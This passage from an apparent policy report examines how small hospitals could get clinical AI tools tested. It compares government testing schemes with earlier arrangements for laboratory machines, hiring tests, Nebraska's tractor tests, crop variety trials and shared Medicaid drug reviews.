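No US agency seems to offer hospitals such a test. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ran pilots with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs government research centres. NIH (2026) reports that researchers were wasting time on tools they had built themselves because they lacked common methods and standards. It recommends an assurance laboratory for biomedical researchers that would write playbooks and develop benchmarks and test methods. In spring 2026 the laboratory was still a recommendation.

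ARPA-H, a US agency that funds high-risk health research, announced a programme called PRECISE-AI in 2024. It pays research teams to develop software that would detect when a clinical AI tool has become less accurate, find the cause and help correct it. Such software could eventually save a small hospital much of its monitoring work, but the programme does not monitor products for hospitals.

The table compares the schemes from a small deployer's point of view.

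| Scheme | Who can apply | Price | Whose data | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEF-Health | Developers | Discounted or free for small companies | Partner sites' | Open to applicants |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Developers, with deployers as partners | Mostly free for small companies | Depends on the project | Original deadline was August 2026 |
| UK AI Airlock | Mainly developers | Not stated | Past or synthetic data, kept apart from patient care | Third phase funded to 2029 |
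| Singapore sandbox | Developers and deployers of generative AI | Advice free; testers may charge | The applicant's own application | 30 applications tested by May |
| India's BODH | Developers | Not stated | Indian patients' | Under development in May |
| NIST face recognition tests | Developers | Free | NIST's image collections | Running continuously |
| NPL police test | Nobody; the Home Office commissioned it | Paid by the government | Volunteers and London custody photographs | Published December 2025 |
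| NIH laboratory | Biomedical researchers | Not stated | Not decided | Recommended |

Starting with developers makes sense because they can correct a fault for every customer at once, and small developers may also struggle to pay for tests. If TEF-Health helps a start-up find that its readmission model fails on elderly patients, every hospital that later buys the model can benefit, provided the start-up fixes the model or discloses the failure. But under most of the schemes, a small hospital has no way to request a test of a product it has already installed.

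### $50 billion for rural health

Governments are spending far more on getting AI into small organisations than on testing it there. The US Rural Health Transformation Program will give states $50 billion over five years for many kinds of rural health care, and some states are using part of it for AI. Zionts and Tahir of KFF Health News report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (2026) that there is little evidence that AI improves rural patients' health or access to care. It is also unclear how well states will track and publish the results of what they buy.

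Some rural hospitals already benefit from AI. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at Cherry County Hospital in Nebraska, told the reporters that it saves clinicians time and reduces burnout. Such hospitals would lose some of these benefits if they had to wait until every tool had a local evaluation. But states could pay for some testing without much delay, because an evaluation costs very little compared with the programme's budget. One tenth of one per cent of that budget is $50 million. At the earlier estimate of $26,300 for a hospital's first-year evaluation, that would pay for about 1,900 evaluations, more than one for each critical access hospital in the country.

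A state could pay for one test across all its hospitals that use the same model, and give each hospital some hours of an analyst's time to check its own records. Paying for separate tests at all 1,900 hospitals would be a poor use of the money, since most of the hospitals have too few patients for precise results. The grant could require the developer to cooperate and the state to publish the results.

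### Cost, delay and false reassurance

Central tests are best suited to products that many deployers share, such as the police database or the models built into a leading record system. Suppose a government spends $500,000 testing a readmission model that 1,000 small hospitals use. If a fully relevant result is worth $10,000 to each hospital, as in the earlier example, the test pays for itself even if each hospital gets only 5% of that value. If only 20 hospitals use the model, even a fully relevant result would be worth $200,000 in total, less than half the cost of the test. Hospitals that buy unusual products would still need some other source of help.

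Public testing can also be slow. The Home Office commissioned the face recognition test in winter 2023 and published the results two years later. A note-writing tool's underlying language model might change several times in that period. NIST reduces the problem by accepting new versions for testing throughout the year, but that didn't help with a police system running software from 2020. Results would be more useful if they named the exact version tested and deployers had to report which version they used.

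A fixed national test dataset can also become unrepresentative over time, the MHRA warns, and developers could fit their products to it if they used the same data for development and assessment. Keeping the data secret helps prevent such fitting, and adding new cases every year helps with both problems. Both measures cost money, and the experts in the Airlock's workshops had not settled who should own and maintain such a dataset.

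A government that wants to promote AI may be reluctant to publish bad news about it. The Home Office chose the police algorithm, commissioned its test and controlled when the results came out. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier. Even entirely independent measurements by the laboratory could reach the public too late. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology.

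How people use a product after it passes may be the hardest problem to fix. Under police rules, a face match is only a lead, which officers must confirm with other evidence. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know this, and that some users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. Participants in the Airlock likewise expected people to check an AI's output less carefully as they came to trust it. A hospital might skip checking its readmission model on its own patients because the model has passed a national test, although the MHRA cautions that national test data may not be a substitute for local validation.

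## How have other sectors tested for buyers who could not?

Doctors' offices, small employers, farmers and US state governments have all had to buy products they could not properly test themselves. Each group eventually got help. The kind of help depended on the product, because a tractor's engine delivers about the same power in every county, but a wheat variety can do well in one and badly in the next.

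### Laboratory machines

Suppose the 25-bed hospital buys a machine that measures potassium in blood. It can't repeat the manufacturer's studies, and US law doesn't require it to. The FDA reviews the machine, and the hospital's laboratory does a small check before reporting patients' results. These rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). An earlier law covered only hospital laboratories and those that tested samples from other states, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*. CLIA extended federal standards to small laboratories in doctors' offices.

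Section 493.1253 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements* requires a laboratory to show that its accuracy, precision and range of measurable values are comparable to the manufacturer's. The laboratory also has to verify that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, explains the procedure in a six-page brochure, *Verification of Performance Specifications*. Staff can check accuracy by measuring samples with a known potassium level, and precision by having several people measure the same samples on different days. The manufacturer may supply the samples and the procedure, but the laboratory's own staff must take part and its director must approve the results. A laboratory with two identical machines has to check both.

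CMS leaves the number of samples to the laboratory director. To check a manufacturer's range of normal values, laboratories commonly test 20 healthy people and accept the range if no more than two fall outside it. A range that suits the local population, so that 5% of healthy people fall outside it, passes this check 92% of the time, while a range that 25% fall outside fails 91% of the time.

Twenty people are enough here because the check is meant to detect a large error, and each potassium reading is either close to the known value or not. But if the readmission model gives a patient a 20% risk and the patient stays well, the prediction may still have been right, so the hospital needs many patients to judge the model.

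The laboratory must keep checking the machine once it is in use. On each day of testing, it generally has to run two control samples with different concentrations. It must also run controls after a complete change of reagents (the chemicals the machine uses) or a major repair, before it resumes testing patients. A laboratory that modifies an approved test must also measure characteristics it could otherwise have taken from the manufacturer, such as which other substances interfere with the result. Some simple tests with a low risk of error are exempt from all these requirements.

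CLIA also requires proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. There are usually three rounds a year, with five samples in each. Staff must treat the samples like any patient's and may not discuss them with other laboratories before the deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends its samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year. The usual pass mark is 80%. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful, though regulators may order training instead of a penalty the first time.

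A round of five samples can expose only poor laboratories. A laboratory that gets a fifth of its samples wrong would still pass a round 74% of the time, and has only about a 17% chance of failing at least two of the year's three rounds. The proficiency testing requirement also covers only a limited list of tests, according to CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024).

The laboratories pay for the system through fees, which must cover the government's general costs of running the certification programme. Most fees depend on how many tests a laboratory does each year, with 11 bands ranging from 2,000 or fewer to more than a million. A small laboratory therefore pays lower fees, but checking a new machine costs it about as much as it costs a large laboratory.

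Small laboratories needed the help. In 1994, when they all first had to take part in proficiency testing, doctors' offices and other newly regulated sites failed more often than hospital and independent laboratories. MLO reports that scores have gradually improved under CLIA, but Westgard, a company that trains laboratory staff in quality control, warns that laboratories might be "teaching to the test". In 2006 GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that quality at hospital laboratories might not have improved in recent years. Inspectors usually announced their visits, so laboratories could prepare for them. Because CLIA applies nationwide, there is no comparable group of laboratories outside it to show how much of the improvement it caused.

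A developer could copy proficiency testing by sending every hospital the same five invented patient records. Each hospital would enter them in a test copy of its record system and send back the model's scores. A wrong score would reveal a faulty data feed or an outdated version of the model. Because every hospital gets the same invented patients, the test could not show whether the model suits a hospital's real ones. The method works better for note-writing tools, because staff can play the same five recorded consultations at every clinic and count the errors in the notes.

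The other difference is legal. A laboratory needs a CLIA certificate to test patients' samples, while a hospital can generally start using a readmission model without checking anything.

### Hiring tests

Employers have long bought tests of reasoning or mechanical knowledge from publishers. To find out whether a test predicts good work, an employer needs test scores and performance ratings for enough people in the same job. In the 1960s and 1970s, a typical study included about 68 people. A firm that hires ten clerks a year would take almost seven years to hire that many.

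In 1978 four federal agencies jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978). The guidelines apply when a test screens out a much larger share of one race, sex or ethnic group than of another. The employer then has to show that the test is valid, meaning that it measures or predicts something important to the job. The test's reputation, sales literature and customer testimonials don't count as evidence.

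Section 7 allows an employer to borrow a study from another employer or from the test's publisher. The study must meet the Guidelines' technical standards, and an analysis of both jobs must show that people in them do substantially the same work. The study should also have examined whether the test is fair to the groups that make up a significant part of the local workforce. If it didn't, a borrower with too few employees to examine this itself may use the test until better evidence becomes available. An employer can't borrow a study if other differences between the two workplaces are likely to change the result significantly.

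Section 8 encourages employers to run joint studies. Each member can rely on the result unless its own situation differs in a way that is likely to matter. US electric utilities, for example, have validated tests for power plant operators through their trade association. Members of a joint study share its cost, whereas a publisher that pays for a study recovers the cost from its customers.

Most psychologists at the time thought it was risky for a company to rely on another company's study of a test, because studies of the same kind of test for the same kind of job gave very different results from one company to the next. They concluded that each workplace needed its own study. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that the results of small local studies mostly reflected chance.

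The usual measure of validity is the correlation (r) between test scores and job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With n employees, its standard error is approximately:

SE = (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

If the true correlation is 0.25 everywhere and each employer studies 68 people, the standard error is 0.115. Chance alone would spread the employers' results from about 0.03 to 0.47. An employer at the bottom of that range would conclude that the test was useless, while one at the top would conclude that it was excellent. Nearly half of the studies would fail to reach statistical significance, even though the test works equally well for every employer.

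Suppose the results from many employers have a standard deviation of 0.14. Squaring this gives a total variance of 0.0196, of which chance accounts for 0.0131, or 67%. The remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08, so the test's real validity varies much less than the raw results do. Schmidt and Hunter also corrected for differences in how reliably supervisors rated performance and how much employees' scores varied. They concluded that validity often generalises from one employer to another.

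Later work reduced the estimated size of the effect. An employer knows the job performance only of people it hired. If it hired only high scorers, their scores are similar and the correlation between scores and performance looks too low, much as a model's AUROC falls when all the patients have similar risks. Researchers had routinely raised their estimates to allow for this. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that these increases were too large, because most studies had tested existing employees, whose range of scores the hiring process had usually narrowed much less. They cut the estimated correlation for tests of general reasoning ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had the highest estimate, 0.42, but their validity varied considerably between settings. Other psychologists have defended larger corrections.

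Employers who used the higher figure all repeated its error. Pooling many studies removes most of the chance error, but it can't correct a wrong assumption that every study shares. If a developer's definition of readmission leaves out returns to other hospitals, a test at 100 hospitals will leave them out at every site.

The Guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which interprets the law for the US government, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the government's personnel office removed references to them from its own rules, effective 31 July, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, scheduled a final decision on its own version for November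 2026, and a withdrawal would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2025) opposes withdrawal and wants a modernised version if the agencies go ahead. Its members develop and validate hiring tests, so they have a professional interest in high demand for validation. Experts interviewed by Maurer (2026) in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* advised employers to continue their validation studies. Employers can still face lawsuits under the Act itself, and the government's legal opinion doesn't bind the courts.

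The statistical case for borrowing studies is stronger than the evidence about its use. No one seems to have counted how many small employers have used borrowed studies, or measured whether the studies led them to hire better people.

For AI, the argument applies mainly to ranking. An employer with ten vacancies can hire the ten highest scorers without knowing exactly how well each will perform. But the 25-bed hospital's nurse phones every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, so the hospital also needs those predictions to be accurate. The small employer can use a job analysis, an established method, to decide whether another company is similar, but hospitals have no equivalent that covers recording habits, follow-up care and patients' illnesses.

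### Nebraska's tractor law

Wilmot Crozier, a Nebraska farmer, bought a tractor in 1916 that proved unreliable, and nobody in the state stocked parts or offered maintenance for it. He was later elected to the state legislature and helped write a law to protect other buyers, according to the Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020). The legislature approved it almost unanimously in March 1919 (*The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927*, Gas Engine Magazine, 1970).

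A farmer could drive a tractor around a dealer's yard but had no equipment to measure its power or fuel use. According to Farm Collector, about 160 companies were making tractors in the US in 1920, so a brand name was a poor guide. The law required a test of one ordinary production tractor of each model sold in the state. Engineers at the state university measured its performance, and a board of three engineers compared the results with the manufacturer's advertising. Manufacturers paid for the tests but could not choose a lenient tester, because the law named the university.

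The University of Nebraska published the results of its tractor tests. *The Nebraska Tractor Law and Rules for Official Tractor Tests* lists the law's stated aims as encouraging better tractors and helping farmers use them successfully. Manufacturers sold the same models elsewhere, so a farmer in Kansas could use the results without paying. Nebraska's market alone was apparently large enough to make manufacturers submit to testing. A speaker in the Nebraska Legislature (1986) described the state as still the only one with such a law.

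The laboratory has tested more than 1,750 models. It now follows test codes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and all 29 countries that use the codes must accept an approved report from any of them. This suggests that manufacturers and governments trust the measurements, but it doesn't show how much farmers benefited. Weak companies might have failed even without the law, and a comparison with other states would understate any benefit because farmers there could read the results too.

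A single test works for tractors because engine power depends almost entirely on the tractor. But soft ground reduces how much a tractor can pull, so a farmer with wet clay can't expect to match the test-track figure. An AI system's AUROC depends much more on where somebody measures it. A tractor also changes only through wear after the farmer buys it, whereas a developer can update an AI system the day after a test.

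### Crop variety trials

Farmers can't rely on one central test to choose seed. Suppose wheat variety A yields 5.0 tonnes per hectare in a dry county and 6.8 in a wet one, while variety B yields 4.4 and 7.6. Their averages are nearly equal, at 5.9 and 6.0, but a farmer in the dry county loses 0.6 tonnes per hectare by planting B, and one in the wet county loses 0.8 by planting A.

A farmer can't easily find out alone which of two seed varieties yields more. If one grows in one field and the other in another, the difference may come from the soil, and a single dry summer could reverse the result. Public universities in US farming states therefore run variety trials in several places each year. They plant each variety in several small plots, arranged at random so that no variety gets all the best soil, then weigh the harvest and publish the yields. Seed companies commonly pay a fee for each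 variety they enter. In Britain, cereal growers help pay for national trials through a compulsory levy, so they can't use the results without contributing.

The organisers of a trial usually gain more from an extra site than from an extra plot at the same site. Suppose B's real advantage over A varies between farms in a region with a standard deviation of 0.4 tonnes. Within a farm, the difference between two neighbouring plots varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.6. With k sites and m pairs of plots at each, the standard error of B's average advantage is:

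SE = √(0.4²/k + 0.6²/(k × m))

| Layout of 16 pairs of plots | Standard error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|
| 16 pairs at one site | 0.43 |
| 4 pairs at each of 4 sites | 0.25 |
| 1 pair at each of 16 sites | 0.18 |

By the same calculation, testing a readmission model on 1,000 patients at each of 16 hospitals is better than testing it on 16,000 patients at one. However, even if the average were known exactly, a farmer would still face the 0.4-tonne variation between farms. Organisers reduce this variation by reporting results separately for areas with similar soil and rainfall.

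Companies replace many seed varieties within a few years, so a farmer who waits for three seasons of trial results may get them when the variety is about to leave the market. Farmers often have to combine a few results for a new variety with a longer record for an old one.

The trials measure something farmers can't learn from a seed catalogue, and farmers can check the advice against their own harvest. That is a better argument for the trials than rising crop yields, because breeding, fertiliser and machinery improved over the same period. A hospital gets much weaker feedback on its readmission model than farmers get on the advice, because the nurse's calls change the outcomes the model predicts.

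The trials also depend on knowing which places are alike. A farmer can use maps of soil and rainfall to find the most similar trial site. A rural hospital in Montana may resemble one in Maine more than it resembles the city hospital an hour away, but nobody has mapped which hospitals are alike for testing AI. Researchers would first have to find out which differences between hospitals change a model's performance.

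### Shared reviews of medicines

US states run Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and have to decide which drugs to prefer. When several drugs treat the same condition, a state needs to know whether the expensive one works better. The trials are often already published, but finding and judging them takes months of specialist work for each group of drugs, and there are dozens of groups.

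Oregon began commissioning such reviews in the early 2000s, and other states joined it in the Drug Effectiveness Review Project, run from Oregon Health & Science University. Member states jointly choose which drugs to review and which questions to ask. Researchers then search for trials, judge their quality and summarise the benefits and harms, but don't recommend a drug. Each state's committee decides using the review and the prices that the state negotiates separately.

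Members fund the reviews through annual fees. If 15 states share a $300,000 review (an illustrative figure), each pays $20,000. A small state gets the same review as a large one. The project published its early reviews, so nonmember states could use them for free. Members paid anyway, perhaps partly because they could choose the questions.

States have kept the project going for two decades, which suggests they find the reviews useful. It is harder to show that the reviews saved money or improved patients' health, because states that used them also negotiated discounts and restricted access to some drugs, and because two committees could read the same review and prefer different drugs. Drug companies objected that the reviews relied too heavily on randomised trials, which often leave out older and sicker patients.

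Reviewers can share only evidence that somebody has produced. Many drug trials compare a new drug with a placebo, so the reviewers often had little direct evidence on which of two drugs worked better. They would have far less evidence on AI, because companies generally need trials to get a new drug approved, whereas few FDA-cleared AI devices are linked to registered trials.

A drug also keeps the same ingredients while it is on sale, so a ten-year-old trial can still be useful. Its effects vary between patients, but usually not because hospitals record diagnoses differently. A review of AI studies would have to state which version each study tested and how similar its hospitals were to the reader's own. It might still help small hospitals rule out products that had failed everywhere they were tested.

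### Which arrangement suits which AI system?

One central test is enough when performance varies little by place. When it varies more, adding a small local check can work, but only if the check is precise enough to detect the differences. When the differences are important but too hard for a single buyer to measure, someone has to run trials in several regions. Under any of these arrangements, a product that changes often needs new tests for new versions.

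| Product | Variation between places | Changes to the product | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | Small for engine power | New models, but each stays the same | One central test |
| Medicine | Usually small | Almost none | One shared review, updated as trials appear |
| Hiring test | Moderate | Rare | Joint study, with a comparison of the jobs |
| Laboratory machine | Moderate, and easy to detect | New reagents | Central test and small local check |
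| Crop variety | Large | New varieties every year | Repeated regional trials |
| Stable readmission model | Moderate for ranking, larger for calibration | Every few years | Test at many hospitals and small local check |
| Note-writing system | Probably moderate | Several times a year | Central test of each version and repeated local check |

Different measures of the readmission model need different testing arrangements. The 25-bed hospital has too few readmissions to measure precisely how well the model ranks patients by risk (its AUROC), so it should rely on a test across many hospitals for that measure, as the small employer relies on a study done elsewhere.

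Calibration is different because its errors can be much larger. Comparing a year's predicted and actual readmissions is imprecise but good enough to catch a large error, as is the laboratory's check on 20 healthy people.

If the model's ranking varied widely between hospitals, it would need something closer to crop trials, with separate results for different kinds of hospital.

Unlike a tractor or a medicine, a model needs retesting even if it never changes, because its performance can drift, as happened with the heart-surgery model EuroSCORE.

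For a note-writing system, the speed of the test matters most. If a readmission model changes every three years, a six-month test that starts at release gives buyers a result for 83% of each version's life. If a note-writing system changes every three months, the same test would finish three months after the version had been replaced. If testers got early access or could finish in a week, buyers would have results for most of the version's life.

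A central laboratory could test each new version on many recorded consultations, including ones with strong accents and from different medical specialties. The clinic could keep 40 of its own recorded visits, with a clinician's list of what each note should contain, and rerun the recordings after every update, much as a laboratory runs control samples after changing its reagents. This is cheap only if the clinic can trust an automated grader to score the new drafts. The clinic would also have to replace some of the 40 visits as its patients and services change.

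A new AI system has to be tested at several sites before anyone can place it in the table with confidence. Schmidt and Hunter could separate real differences from chance only because hundreds of employers had already published their studies. For most AI products, a small hospital can't yet tell whether performance will be much the same everywhere, as with a tractor, or will depend on local conditions, as with seed.
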